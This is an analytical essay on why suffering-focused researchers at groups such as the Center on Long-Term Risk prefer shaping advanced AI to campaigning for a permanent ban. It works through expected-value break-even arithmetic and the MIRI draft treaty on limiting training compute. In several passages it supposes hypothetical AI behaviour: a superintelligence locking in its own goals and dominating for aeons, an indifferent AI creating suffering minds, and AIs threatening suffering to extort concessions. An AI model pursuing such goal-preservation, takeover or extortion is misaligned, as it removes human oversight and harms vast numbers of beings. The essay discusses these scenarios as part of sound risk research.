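# Why suffering-focused strategists favour shaping AI over advocating a ban

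## Suffering risks, bans and the choice between them

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale. Most people who study s-risks work in or near effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how money and time can do the most good. They prioritise preventing suffering over creating happiness, and many fear AI in particular. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British research charity, expects that if a large share of future beings is ever locked into misery, powerful AI systems will most likely have played a part.

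Those two convictions seem to favour never building superintelligence, which is AI that would far outperform every human at practically every mental task. Humanity would give up a great deal of possible happiness, but that loss weighs little on suffering-focused values, and humanity would also escape the largest harms that anyone in the field has described. Yet the main suffering-focused organisations have not made it their goal to get the world to renounce superintelligence. They have mostly worked on how advanced AI turns out if somebody builds it.

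Brian Tomasik, whose essays started much of this work, illustrates the puzzle most clearly. In 2013 he wrote that if he had a button to stop post-humans from colonising the galaxy, and had to decide immediately, he would press it. He thought it about 70 per cent likely that colonisation would do more harm than good. Yet in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, revised until 2019), he argues that people who fear such suffering should not focus on stopping the technologies that lead to it. His reasons are that "someone will continue them", that halting them would take extreme measures, and that a deal with the enthusiasts would achieve more. He had some doubts about this. In March 2013 he added a note to the piece about the button, saying that he had become less convinced by his own defence of the people who work to secure humanity's survival, and more worried that they were causing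 astronomical suffering in expectation.

The button was about space colonisation rather than superintelligence, but this literature links the two. Tomasik expects human-level digital minds within a few hundred years at most, whereas making other planets habitable would take thousands, so machines would probably colonise space before humans could. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor draw a closer link in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), arguing that almost any powerful AI would have reason to spread into space, whatever its final goal, because most resources are there.

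### What counts as an s-risk

Althaus and Gloor define s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. Expected suffering is the average across the ways the future might go, weighted by their probabilities. The comparison is therefore with the other suffering the future may hold, not with its happiness.

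Many people would call a future very good if it had an astronomically large population in which 99 per cent flourished and 1 per cent suffered greatly. It would also be an s-risk come true, because 1 per cent of such a population is enough miserable lives to make up a sizeable part of all the suffering one should have expected the future to contain. Althaus and Gloor add that the comparison should include only suffering that present actions can influence, so any vast amounts of misery in regions nobody will ever reach do not raise the threshold for an s-risk.

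In their journal article *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor instead compare against past suffering. They define an s-risk as involving severe suffering in amounts far greater than everything humans and animals on Earth have suffered so far. The two definitions mostly pick out the same outcomes, but they can differ for someone who already expects a terrible future, since that person could regard an outcome worse than all of Earth's history as small by comparison. The relative definition is more useful for setting priorities, and this report uses it from here on.

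Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually colonise tens of millions of galaxies. If those figures are even roughly right, a small fraction of these lives going badly would involve more suffering than every war, famine and disease so far combined.

S-risks and existential risks overlap but are not the same. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Painless extinction would be an existential catastrophe but would involve no s-risk, at least none caused by humanity. The future with one sufferer in every hundred would involve an s-risk without being an existential catastrophe.

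AI could lead to suffering on this scale by at least three routes:

- **Indifference.** An AI with no concern for suffering might create great numbers of suffering minds, as workers, as simulations or as parts of its own software, for even a slight gain towards its goals.
- **Deliberate cruelty.** People or AI systems with sadistic or hateful motives might use advanced technology to make others suffer on purpose.
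- **Conflict.** When powerful factions compete, a ruthless one might threaten to cause suffering in order to extort concessions from a compassionate one, and might then carry out the threat.

Any particular story of this kind is speculative. Althaus and Gloor reply that only one of many possible stories has to come true, and that people tend to underestimate the probability of "this or that or that". This is a fair reply, though it doesn't establish how likely such an outcome is. They also concede that some of the same mechanisms could create happy minds by accident. The good and bad accidents might cancel out for someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally, but not for someone who gives suffering more weight, so the size of the worry depends on values as well as forecasts.

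### Suffering-focused and downside-focused views

Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods. Sotala and Gloor list four of the intuitions that lead people to such views. Prioritarians think that helping someone matters more the worse off that person is. Others think it is important to make existing people happy but see no comparable reason to create new happy people, since nobody suffers from never having existed. Some hold that no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Others, in a tradition that runs through Buddhism and Epicureanism, see happiness as the absence of suffering, so they think a new contented being adds nothing of intrinsic value to the world.

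The claim that a world without superintelligence "forgoes little" is stronger on some of these views than on others. Someone with the Buddhist or Epicurean intuition sees no loss in an empty galaxy, but a moderate prioritarian may see quite a large one.

Althaus and Gloor express the point as an exchange rate. Let H be the happiness that one expects the future to contain, S the suffering, and k the number of units of happiness that one thinks necessary to outweigh one unit of suffering. Ensuring that there is a future is then worthwhile, by one's own lights, only if

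H / S > k.

Suppose two people agree on all the facts, including that H / S is 100. The one who sets k at 10 should want the future to happen, while the one who sets k at 1,000 should hope it does not. Althaus and Gloor think H / S is above one, and plausibly well above it, on a scale where extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. They reject the figure of 1,000,000 to 1, which notable effective altruists had given them in conversation, as far too high. They also think most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely and very good scenarios, so the median future looks worse than the average.

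Writers in this field also use a wider term, "downside-focused", for any view that in practice, given what we know about the world, mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely. Someone with such a view might care most about suffering, violated rights or inequality. The label also depends on empirical beliefs, so someone who treats happiness and suffering as symmetrical would still count as downside-focused if they became convinced that suffering is much easier to prevent than happiness is to create.

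### Four kinds of halt

"Stopping AI" can mean at least four things, which differ in what would bring the halt to an end.

A *permanent ban*, also called relinquishment, is a worldwide decision never to build superintelligent AI. Stop AI, a non-violent civil resistance organisation, demands that governments permanently ban the development of any AI smarter than humans. Its members give human extinction and mass job loss as their leading reasons and do not single out astronomical suffering.

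A *conditional prohibition* lasts until stated conditions hold. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. In a comment the institute published in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that this "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but simply a demand for adequate safety measures.

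A *pause* is a temporary halt to frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems. The best-known example is a March 2023 open letter, also from the Future of Life Institute. Its signatories wanted developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

*Regulated pacing* lets developers continue without a halt, but under rules that limit how quickly they may advance or require them to pass safety tests before each new step.

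"Moratorium" is a convenient word for either a pause or a conditional prohibition, but it is best not used for a permanent ban. Russell's use is evidently narrower still. The puzzle about suffering-focused people concerns the permanent ban. A pause ends with developers going back to work, and a conditional prohibition ends, if all goes as its supporters hope, with somebody building superintelligence under reliable control. The people in control could then use it to simulate whole ecosystems of wild animals, most of which die painfully soon after birth. Tomasik takes that possibility seriously. A scientific consensus on safety and control would not rule it out, and the public might approve of it. Of the four proposals, only the permanent ban is meant to bring about the world that Tomasik's button would have secured.

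An argument against campaigning for a permanent ban may therefore not apply to a moratorium. A permanent ban has to hold forever against every government and company that may one day want to break it, while a six-month pause has to hold only for six months. People may also want a pause for reasons unrelated to relinquishment, usually to give safety research time to catch up.

### The people and organisations

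Tomasik began posting essays on utilitarianism in 2006 and left Microsoft in October 2013 to concentrate on research, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. The institute was founded in July 2013 and grew out of a student group in Switzerland. Its successor organisation credits Tomasik with much of the early pioneering thinking. The term "s-risk" dates from 2016, the same year as Althaus and Gloor's essay. Gloor has since written at length about how suffering-focused altruists should set their priorities.

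In March 2020 the Foundational Research Institute renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). It had moved to London, and its staff had come to find the old name confusing and too grand for a small group (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). They left "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity and activism.

Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded a second organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), in the same year, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Reducing Suffering* entry. Baumann, a former quantitative trader, wrote *Avoiding the Worst*, a book about s-risks. Vinding studied mathematics in Copenhagen and wrote *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), according to CRS's *Team* page. The circle is small, and Baumann, for instance, also sat on CLR's board in 2022, so agreement between the two organisations on strategy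 should not count as independent.

Neither organisation has made a permanent ban its programme. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says on its *About us* page that it wants to deal with the worst outcomes that building and using advanced AI might bring, and that it currently focuses on harmful propensities in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists two streams of research, one on the personas that AI models adopt and one on ways for AIs to bargain without disaster. In its review of the previous year, CLR (2025) reported that it was drafting policies to propose to AI companies, which suggests that it does not hope to close them.

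The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) has a broader remit. Its *About us* page lists three areas of research: how best to reduce suffering under great uncertainty, the ethics of giving suffering priority, and how advanced AI or space expansion could lead to the worst outcomes. The third could in principle lead CRS to recommend a ban, but CRS does not list one among its aims, and it stresses cooperation and the danger of doing more harm than good.

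Mission statements like these are evidence of where the effort goes, but only weak evidence of why. For the reasons, we have to look to individual writers. Tomasik thinks suffering reducers should think less about whether a spacefaring future happens and more about how to make it better if it does. Althaus and Gloor advise s-risk reducers to complement, rather than fight, other people's efforts to give humanity a cosmic future, by "taking care of the things that could go wrong".

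Vinding comes closest to addressing a moratorium in *Thoughts on AI pause* (2024), where he writes that he is "by no means opposed" to advocating a pause and that a person could reasonably conclude it was worth doing. But he doubts that it is among the best ways to reduce future suffering, partly because he finds other work more promising and partly because he suspects that most realistic pauses would not be clearly beneficial. People usually want a pause so that humanity can keep control of AI, and he points out that humans in control could also bring about terrible outcomes. He cites Tomasik's estimate of a 52 per cent chance that human-controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI) would lead to less suffering, in expectation, than uncontrolled AGI. With odds so close to even, more time to secure human control is worth much less to a suffering reducer than to most other people.

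But the 52 per cent compares two futures that both contain advanced AI. It doesn't measure whether either would be better than a future without advanced AI, so a suffering reducer could accept Vinding's doubts about a pause and still want a permanent ban.

Some people who share nearly all of Tomasik and Vinding's ethical views disagree with them about strategy and support a moratorium. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for one, has supporters who mainly want to reduce the intense suffering that powerful AI might cause and are less concerned about human extinction.

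### The argument for shaping AI

Pressing Tomasik's button would have required no money or work, and it would have been certain to succeed without side effects. A political campaign takes money and years of work that could have gone elsewhere, it may fail, and it may change who ends up building AI and how they regard people who worry about suffering. Someone can therefore consistently be willing to press the button but not to join the campaign. Whether it is also wise not to join depends on how the campaign compares with *shaping AI*, which means trying to change how advanced AI turns out if somebody builds it.

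Most of the premises are in Tomasik's essay, while Vinding and CLR supply others. The argument could still hold if some of them were false. For example, even if a ban were certain to reduce suffering, it might not be worth working for if nobody could bring it about. The argument would be much weaker if shaping didn't work. If nothing people do today can make the worst outcomes less likely once AI exists, even a very small chance of a ban begins to look like the best chance available.

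Set out in full, the premises are these:

1. A given amount of effort prevents more expected suffering when people spend it on how AI turns out than when they spend it on whether anyone builds AI.
2. Campaigners have very little chance of winning a permanent worldwide ban and of keeping it in force.
3. If careful developers stop, less careful ones will build advanced AI instead, and the outcome will contain more suffering.
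4. A campaign against AI would cost suffering-focused people allies, and with them the chance of a compromise that takes future suffering into account.
5. Even a successful halt might not reduce suffering, and could increase it.
6. Researchers can develop safeguards that make the worst outcomes less likely, or less severe, if somebody builds advanced AI.
7. Researchers can reduce the chance that conflict between advanced AIs leads to suffering on a vast scale.
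8. Advocates can make it more likely that the people who govern advanced AI care about suffering, including the suffering of animals and of artificial minds.

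## Changing whether AI is built or how it turns out

The first premise is about opportunity cost, meaning what the same effort could achieve elsewhere. Vinding also gives this as one reason for preferring other work to campaigning for a pause. Tomasik had already made a numerical comparison of this kind in 2013, in the piece about the button. He was writing about space colonisation, but the calculation is the same if we replace "colonisation happens" with "somebody builds superintelligence".

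Suppose, he wrote, that a given amount of resources could change the probability of colonisation by 10^-6 per cent, or one chance in a hundred million. Suppose the same resources could instead reduce the suffering we should expect from colonisation, if it happens, by 2 × 10^-6 per cent. Let p be the probability of colonisation and S the suffering it would bring, so that expected suffering is p × S. Then:

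- making colonisation less likely prevents 10^-8 × S
- making it less bad prevents p × 2 × 10^-8 × S

The two are equal when p is exactly one half, and the second is larger at any higher probability.

Tomasik chose these figures to illustrate a possibility, and he gave no evidence that improving the outcome is twice as easy. The factor p is more useful. Improvements help only if colonisation happens, so their expected value has to be multiplied by the chance that it does. This reduces their value only slightly for anyone who thinks colonisation, or AI, is very likely.

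### The break-even point

This first version treats every colonised future as bad, whereas Tomasik gave about a 30 per cent chance that colonisation would reduce suffering, for instance because humanity's descendants might rescue beings elsewhere. He therefore corrected the sum. Count a bad colonised future as -1, a good one as +1 and a future without colonisation as 0. The expected value of colonisation is then

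0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4.

Preventing colonisation is worth 0.4 on this scale and not 1, because some of the futures one prevents would have been good.

Now let d be the amount by which a campaign lowers p, and let b be the amount by which shaping improves the average colonised future, in units of one bad colonisation. The campaign gains 0.4d and shaping gains p × b, so shaping wins when

b > 0.4d / p.

If a campaign lowers the probability from 50 per cent to 49.9 per cent (p = 0.5, d = 0.001), shaping does better when it improves the average outcome by more than 0.0008 of one bad colonisation. Turning 8 in every 10,000 colonised futures from bad to neutral would reach that threshold.

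| Change to the worked case | Shaping wins if b is more than |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0008 |
| Colonisation is likelier (p = 0.9) | 0.00044 |
| Colonisation is unlikely (p = 0.1) | 0.004 |
| The campaign is ten times as effective (d = 0.01) | 0.008 |
| The campaign is a hundred times less effective (d = 0.00001) | 0.000008 |
| Colonisation is 90 per cent likely to be bad | 0.0016 |
| Colonisation is 55 per cent likely to be bad | 0.0002 |

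Most of the disagreement is about d. Becoming certain that colonisation is bad would multiply the threshold by only two and a half, while reasonable people could disagree about d by a factor of thousands. Those who favour shaping think d is tiny, mainly because they doubt that anyone could win and keep a worldwide ban.

Tomasik's button is the extreme case because it would remove the whole probability of colonisation. This makes d equal to p and raises the threshold to 0.4. Shaping would then have to cancel all the net harm of colonisation, which nobody in this field expects to achieve.

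The campaign gains nothing if colonisation is as likely to be good as bad, and it does harm if colonisation is more likely to be good. Shaping AI can still help in both cases. Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* makes a related point that humanity could add to suffering but might also reduce suffering caused by alien civilisations. The essay tentatively concludes that improving the quality of our future is the safest main focus.

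Two things make the threshold harder to reach. If shaping helps only in the 70 per cent of colonised futures that are bad, it has to improve each of those by about 0.0011, not 0.0008. Its effects also have to last. Tomasik conceded that if competition between many uncontrolled powers determines the future, it may hardly matter how humane people were at the start. He thought a single dominant power might be more than 25 per cent likely if humans survive. If shaping lasts only in futures with a single dominant power, and their probability is 25 per cent, the improvement in them has to be four times as large.

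Many projects change both the probability of colonisation and its quality. Tomasik's example was preventing nuclear war. He supposed a 0.4 per cent chance of a war that would prevent colonisation by ending technological progress for good, and a 16 per cent chance of a war that civilisation survived. Avoiding the first kind of war increases expected suffering by 0.4 × 0.004 = 0.0016. Avoiding the second kind leaves a less brutal civilisation, an improvement he valued at 5 per cent of one bad colonisation. With a 20 per cent chance of colonisation, this reduces expected suffering by 0.16 × 0.05 × 0.2, which is also 0.0016. Tomasik admitted that he had rigged the numbers to cancel, though he found them plausible. Halving the 5 per cent would make preventing nuclear war harmful on his values.

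Tomasik's March 2013 doubts about the essay's argument apply to this kind of case. His note contains no new figures, so we can't tell which input he had changed, but he seems to have trusted the side benefits of preventing extinction less. That is a reason to doubt broad efforts to make civilisation more stable, but less of a reason to doubt work aimed directly at future suffering, such as promoting concern for artificial minds, which the essay also recommended.

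### Aiming at the worst futures

Tomasik expected quality to matter more than probability because the worst futures could be orders of magnitude worse than a typical bad one. Rare disasters can greatly affect an average if they are bad enough. The 5 per cent in his nuclear example could represent a 5 per cent chance that war makes the future twice as bad, or a 0.5 per cent chance that war makes it eleven times as bad.

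Gloor illustrates this with two kinds of future, each with a 10 per cent chance of happening. In "business as usual", life on Earth continues with its present poverty, factory farms and short-lived wild animals. In "astronomical suffering", civilisation spreads through space and creates vast amounts of suffering, with little or no happiness. An altruist who turned every business-as-usual future into a paradise would prevent far less suffering than one who cut the chance of astronomical suffering from 10 per cent to 9. If the second kind of future contains a million times as much suffering as the first, that one-point reduction prevents 100,000 times as much suffering as creating the paradise.

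This shows which futures to worry about, but it doesn't settle whether to shape AI or stop it, since a successful ban would also prevent the astronomical futures that AI would bring about. Shaping AI has an advantage only if people can target the worst futures. Suppose the worst 1 per cent of AI futures contain half of the expected suffering from AI. Safeguards that made those futures a tenth less likely, and did nothing else, would prevent 5 per cent of the suffering. If every AI future contained the same amount, the same safeguards would prevent only 0.1 per cent. A campaign that reduced the probability of AI by a hundredth of its value would prevent about a hundredth of the suffering from AI however unequal the futures are, provided it made good and bad AI futures less likely in equal proportion.

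Gloor (2016), in *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, says that future suffering probably follows a power law, a pattern in which a few extreme cases make up most of the total. He gives deaths in wars and epidemics as examples. Baumann (2021), in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, is more cautious and suggests several ways to define this concentration precisely. One is that the worst 1 per cent of outcomes account for more than half of expected suffering. Another is that suffering across possible futures has a Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality that runs from 0 to 1, of at least 0.75.

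Baumann finds it plausible that future suffering is the product of many independent factors, such as which values prevail and how well powerful actors cooperate. Suffering would then follow a lognormal distribution, whose inequality depends on a spread parameter, σ, that nobody knows. The Gini coefficient is 0.52 when σ is 1 and 0.84 when σ is 2. The two tests can disagree, because even with σ at 2, when the Gini coefficient is high, the worst 1 per cent of outcomes would hold about 37 per cent of the suffering, which is less than half. With σ at 1, they would hold about 9 per cent.

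Other kinds of harm only moderately support the idea that the worst cases account for most of the total. Baumann accepts that the deadliest wars account for most war deaths, but he is unsure whether the worst crimes do more total harm than the common ones. He is also not convinced that factory farming causes far more suffering than anything else humans do today, given industrial fishing and insect farming. He warns that the worst futures may contain so much suffering because it is hard to prevent there, in which case altruists should work on other futures. He recommends spending a significant share of resources on the worst cases and the rest elsewhere.

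A heavy tail may also contain too many different cases for anyone to target. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* compares the distribution of suffering to word frequency. In a standard collection of American English texts, 0.27 per cent of the words account for half of all usage, but that is still 135 words. A programme against 135 separate sources of suffering wouldn't be narrow. The essay adds that broad work, such as building a movement of people who care about suffering, might prevent more suffering in total even if it does less about the worst cases. This argument is about which kind of shaping to do, and most of the broad work the essay discusses is not a campaign for a ban.

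Comparing options by their expected value may fail if the tails are heavy enough. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution for which the expected value of humanity's future is undefined. Anyone who adds up value impartially and maximises its expectation would then have to say that no real option is ever better than any other. Wilkinson presents this as an absurd result that such views have to avoid. The problem affects shaping and banning AI equally, but it means that one can't keep strengthening the case for targeted work by imagining ever worse futures.

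### AI as a lever on the future

Gloor's main argument for working on AI is that shaping it could have the most lasting influence. We can't predict the next few centuries in detail, he says, but we can try to influence institutions, such as the US Constitution, that will still be there to respond to events. He calls AI "the ultimate lever through which to influence the future", because a superintelligence would probably protect its own goals and might stay in control for millions or even billions of years. If nobody builds such an AI, he expects what altruists achieve in the coming decades to "dilute" as societies change or collapse, and he describes our influence in those futures as "capped" and insignificant by comparison. He also thinks the stakes are higher with AI, since it would turn the most matter and energy into computation, some of which might be capable of suffering.

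However, if a future without AI contains comparatively little suffering, and nothing anyone does there can change the cosmos very much, those low stakes are a reason for a suffering reducer to want that future. Altruists living in it could achieve only a limited amount, but by bringing it about they would avoid all the harm that AI was expected to do. Gloor's argument is therefore a good reason to work on AI rather than on an unrelated cause, if his picture of AI is right. It gives no reason to build AI, and it doesn't by itself favour shaping AI over stopping it.

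Gloor hasn't concluded that AI should go ahead. In *AI pause can be the best course of action*, he says something has gone wrong if people think a pause makes sense only when the risk of ruin from AI is above 50 per cent.

The lever argument does favour shaping in one way. A ban is a human institution, so on Gloor's account it would weaken over time unless each generation renewed it. An AI that protects its goals would keep them without such renewal, so if somebody made those goals more compassionate, the improvement might last as long as the AI did. The same stability would make a mistake in those goals just as lasting.

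Vinding rejected much of this view in 2018, in a paragraph-by-paragraph critique, *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks Gloor conflates two meanings of intelligence, cognitive skill and the general ability to achieve goals. The ability to achieve goals also depends on energy, hardware and the rest of the economy, so a very clever machine would not automatically be able to overpower everyone else, who would have powerful machines too. Vinding therefore considers it extremely unlikely that a single system will take over and impose one fixed goal. Citing the economist Robin Hanson, he adds that competition and outside influence might change the values of even a system built to protect them.

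Vinding doubted that training by trial and error would bring machines much closer to the full range of human abilities, and progress since then has made that part of his critique much harder to defend. His objection to the idea that a single system would dominate doesn't depend on this doubt, because machines could become extremely capable while power remained spread among many of them.

Vinding also represents Gloor's argument as a chain of eight steps, all of which must hold, and multiplies their probabilities. The figures he attributes to Gloor, between 0.93 and 0.99 for each step, give an overall probability of about 0.77. His own much lower figures give about 0.00000004. A probability of 0.5 for every step would give 0.004, and 0.75 would give 0.1. He says the individual numbers are more or less random, chosen to show roughly where he and Gloor stand.

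The calculation is less damaging than it looks. It assumes that AI can matter so much only if all eight steps hold, though several different kinds of AI future might have very high stakes. And a 10 per cent chance, or even 0.4 per cent, is enough if the stakes are thousands of times higher than in other futures. Vinding and Gloor mainly disagree about whether they are that much higher. Vinding thinks that humans with fast spaceships and excellent specialised software could fill space about as thoroughly as an uncontrolled AI, and are more likely to do it. Gloor had anticipated this point in a footnote, saying that AI would colonise space faster and more efficiently. Vinding replies that both kinds of expansion would approach the best possible methods fairly soon on cosmic timescales.

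Gloor doesn't appear to have published a direct reply to Vinding's critique. He last updated his essay in August 2019, after the critique, and kept the passages about the lever and the cap. In the updated version he acknowledges that an AI's workers might be happy as well as miserable. The text Vinding quoted didn't acknowledge this, but Vinding's objection was not about that omission.

If Vinding is right about human-driven colonisation, the case for a ban also becomes weaker. The break-even formula assigns a future without AI a value of zero. Suppose instead that its expected value is -0.2, because people might colonise space anyway and cause suffering there. Stopping AI then raises the expected value only from -0.4 to -0.2, a gain of 0.2 instead of 0.4, and the threshold for shaping in the worked case falls from 0.0008 to 0.0004. Work that helps only if AI takes over also becomes less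 valuable, since it does nothing about the human colonists. Activities that help in either case become more valuable, and Vinding names promoting concern for suffering and extending moral consideration to more kinds of beings.

In his later essay *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding argues that influencing the one AI system that will gain power may require altruists to identify that system in advance, and they could easily back the wrong one. Laws, institutions and shared values might give them more reliable influence over many systems at once.

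### Unknown effects and a small field

The two most important inputs are d, a campaign's effect on the probability of superintelligence, and b, the effect of shaping on the worst outcomes. Nobody has measured either. We can't rerun history without the campaign to measure d, and we can't observe b until advanced AI exists, if it ever does. Researchers can test whether a safeguard changes how today's models behave, but estimating what fraction of future suffering it would prevent requires several further guesses.

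People with more optimistic values face the same difficulty. In March 2025, participants in the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* debated whether it is better, at the margin, to reduce the chance of extinction or to improve the futures in which humanity survives. One contributor observed that people kept asking what anyone could do to make the future better.

Even the sign of b is uncertain. The Center on Long-Term Risk says in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) that many intuitive ways of reducing s-risks can have unintended consequences, and that it is developing tools to judge whether its own projects would reduce these risks or make things worse. That research is sensible, but the uncertainty means that a suffering reducer can't simply assume that shaping has a small positive effect and compare it with an even smaller d.

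The people making these judgements have few resources. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was seeking $400,000 to meet its target budget for 2026. It hoped to hire one to three empirical researchers, one conceptual researcher and a community coordinator, and to keep twelve months of reserves. Its executive director had stepped down in January 2025, and its new research director had left in August. CLR has grown a good deal since 2014, when it spent $28,422, according to its *Transparency* page. But its funding has been unreliable. A shortfall led it to cut its original 2023 budget by 30 per cent, and its staff took voluntary pay cuts. Forethought, which researches AI-enabled coups and the governance of space, was seeking $3.9 million to fund its expansion until June 2027 (*2025 Fundraiser*, 2025).

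A group as small as CLR has no realistic chance of winning a worldwide ban alone. It could join a larger campaign, but d would then be only the difference its own contribution makes. In research, one or two extra people may be a large share of those working on a neglected problem, and AI companies with far more money can adopt what they find. It is therefore plausible that a few hundred thousand dollars achieves more through shaping AI than through campaigning for a ban, as long as the research finds something that works and the companies use it.

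## Whether a permanent ban could be achieved and kept

The second premise is that campaigners have very little chance of winning a permanent worldwide ban and keeping it in force. It rests on Tomasik's guess that "someone will continue" the technologies he fears and that preventing this would take "extreme measures". He doesn't say that preventing it is impossible, and he allows "some small chance" that suffering reducers could turn society against colonising space.

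Applied to AI, the premise covers four separate conditions that a permanent ban would have to meet:

1. The states that could build superintelligence, or stop others from building it, agree to the ban.
2. They can detect violations, including secret ones.
3. They are able and willing to stop a violator.
4. The arrangement lasts for as long as anyone could build superintelligence.

Advocates of a ban have worked out in some detail how states could agree to one, inspect for violations and enforce it. Hardly any of them argue that a ban could last forever, and most don't want it to.

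### Agreement, detection and enforcement

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition, offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure for joining, and impose sanctions where those offers failed. Both countries have to take part, because if only one stops, the other's companies soon catch up.

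The treaty would limit how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Training with more than 10^24 operations would be illegal. DeepSeek used about four times that many for its R1 model. Developers would need approval and supervision for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

Inspectors could check compliance because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Governments would look for existing chips through supply records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. The treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. It would also forbid research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the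 skills for such research, few enough for governments to interview them and watch for signs of forbidden work.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* gives a reason to doubt the detection step. It discusses a proposal for states to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, which requires the United States and China to observe each other's most advanced projects. The article argues that both are prone to fail at this. The problem is smaller for a treaty, because inspectors with a legal right of entry would see much more than spies do, but it remains for any site that a government has managed to hide.

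Scher and colleagues would enforce the treaty first through export controls, diplomacy and sanctions. If those fail, states could turn to "other means at their disposal", which presumably include sabotage and force. The time they would have to act depends on what happens to existing chips under the treaty. If governments destroyed the chips and dismantled the supply chain, a state that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI's plan keeps the chips so that people can keep using today's AI, and its drafters accept that this could give a violator a much shorter path to superintelligence.

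They also accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, but they expect it to appear if leaders come to understand the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same argument on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Under the question *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they write that leaders who expect themselves and their children to die will "sincerely stick to a treaty" and help enforce it.

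This is a reasonable account of how rival states might keep a ban without a world government. But their motive is fear of death, which would disappear if researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence. Most of the coalition would then have no reason to stay. A suffering reducer who wanted a permanent ban would still want one, since people in full control of superintelligence could also fill space with suffering.

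Under MIRI's draft treaty, the halt in fact ends at this point. The conditions for lifting the restrictions may include a long record of success in alignment research (research on giving AI the goals its makers intend) and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. The prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement is also conditional. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and ranged politically from Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. A coalition that broad is good evidence that opposition to superintelligence can cross party lines, but little evidence of support for never building it.

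Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the institute, sets out his own plan in *Keep the Future Human*. He proposes closing the "gates" to AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, while companies go on building powerful tools that lack the full combination. Governments would track computing power and cap how much developers may use to train and run models. Chips could enforce some of the caps through security features like those in modern phones. Developers of the most dangerous systems would be strictly liable for any harm. Aguirre stresses that humanity can decide not to build its replacement, but allows that people may eventually choose to develop more powerful and independent systems once they know how to do so safely.

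### Why permanence is the hard condition

If a ban has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving n years is 0.99^n, which is about 37 per cent for 100 years and under 1 per cent for 500. It would more likely than not collapse within 70 years.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 10 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
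| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A ban that would very probably hold for ten years can therefore be almost certain to fail as a permanent one. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting 500 years, the yearly risk of collapse would have to be at most about 1 in 4,700. Few political arrangements are that stable. War, a change of government in a leading state or a secret project could end the ban, and even the suspicion of a secret project might be enough. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders would have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

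The calculation assumes that the yearly risk never changes. A defender of permanent bans could object that the first years may be the most dangerous, and that building superintelligence may become unthinkable after a few generations. Whether the risk rises or falls over time matters more than where it starts. If the risk began at 1 per cent a year and halved every decade, the ban would have about an 82 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely. If it doubled every decade instead, the ban would have less than a 4 per cent chance of lasting 50 years.

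These odds also lower d, the amount by which a campaign reduces the probability of superintelligence, in the comparison with shaping AI. Suppose a campaign makes a ban one percentage point more likely, and the ban has a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting 500 years. Over that period the campaign reduces the probability of superintelligence by at most 0.007 percentage points. If that probability starts at one half, as in the earlier worked case, shaping would need to improve the average outcome by only about 0.00006 of one bad colonisation to match the campaign. If the ban were certain to last, the threshold would be about 0.008. These figures leave out the value of delay itself, which could be considerable if people used the time well.

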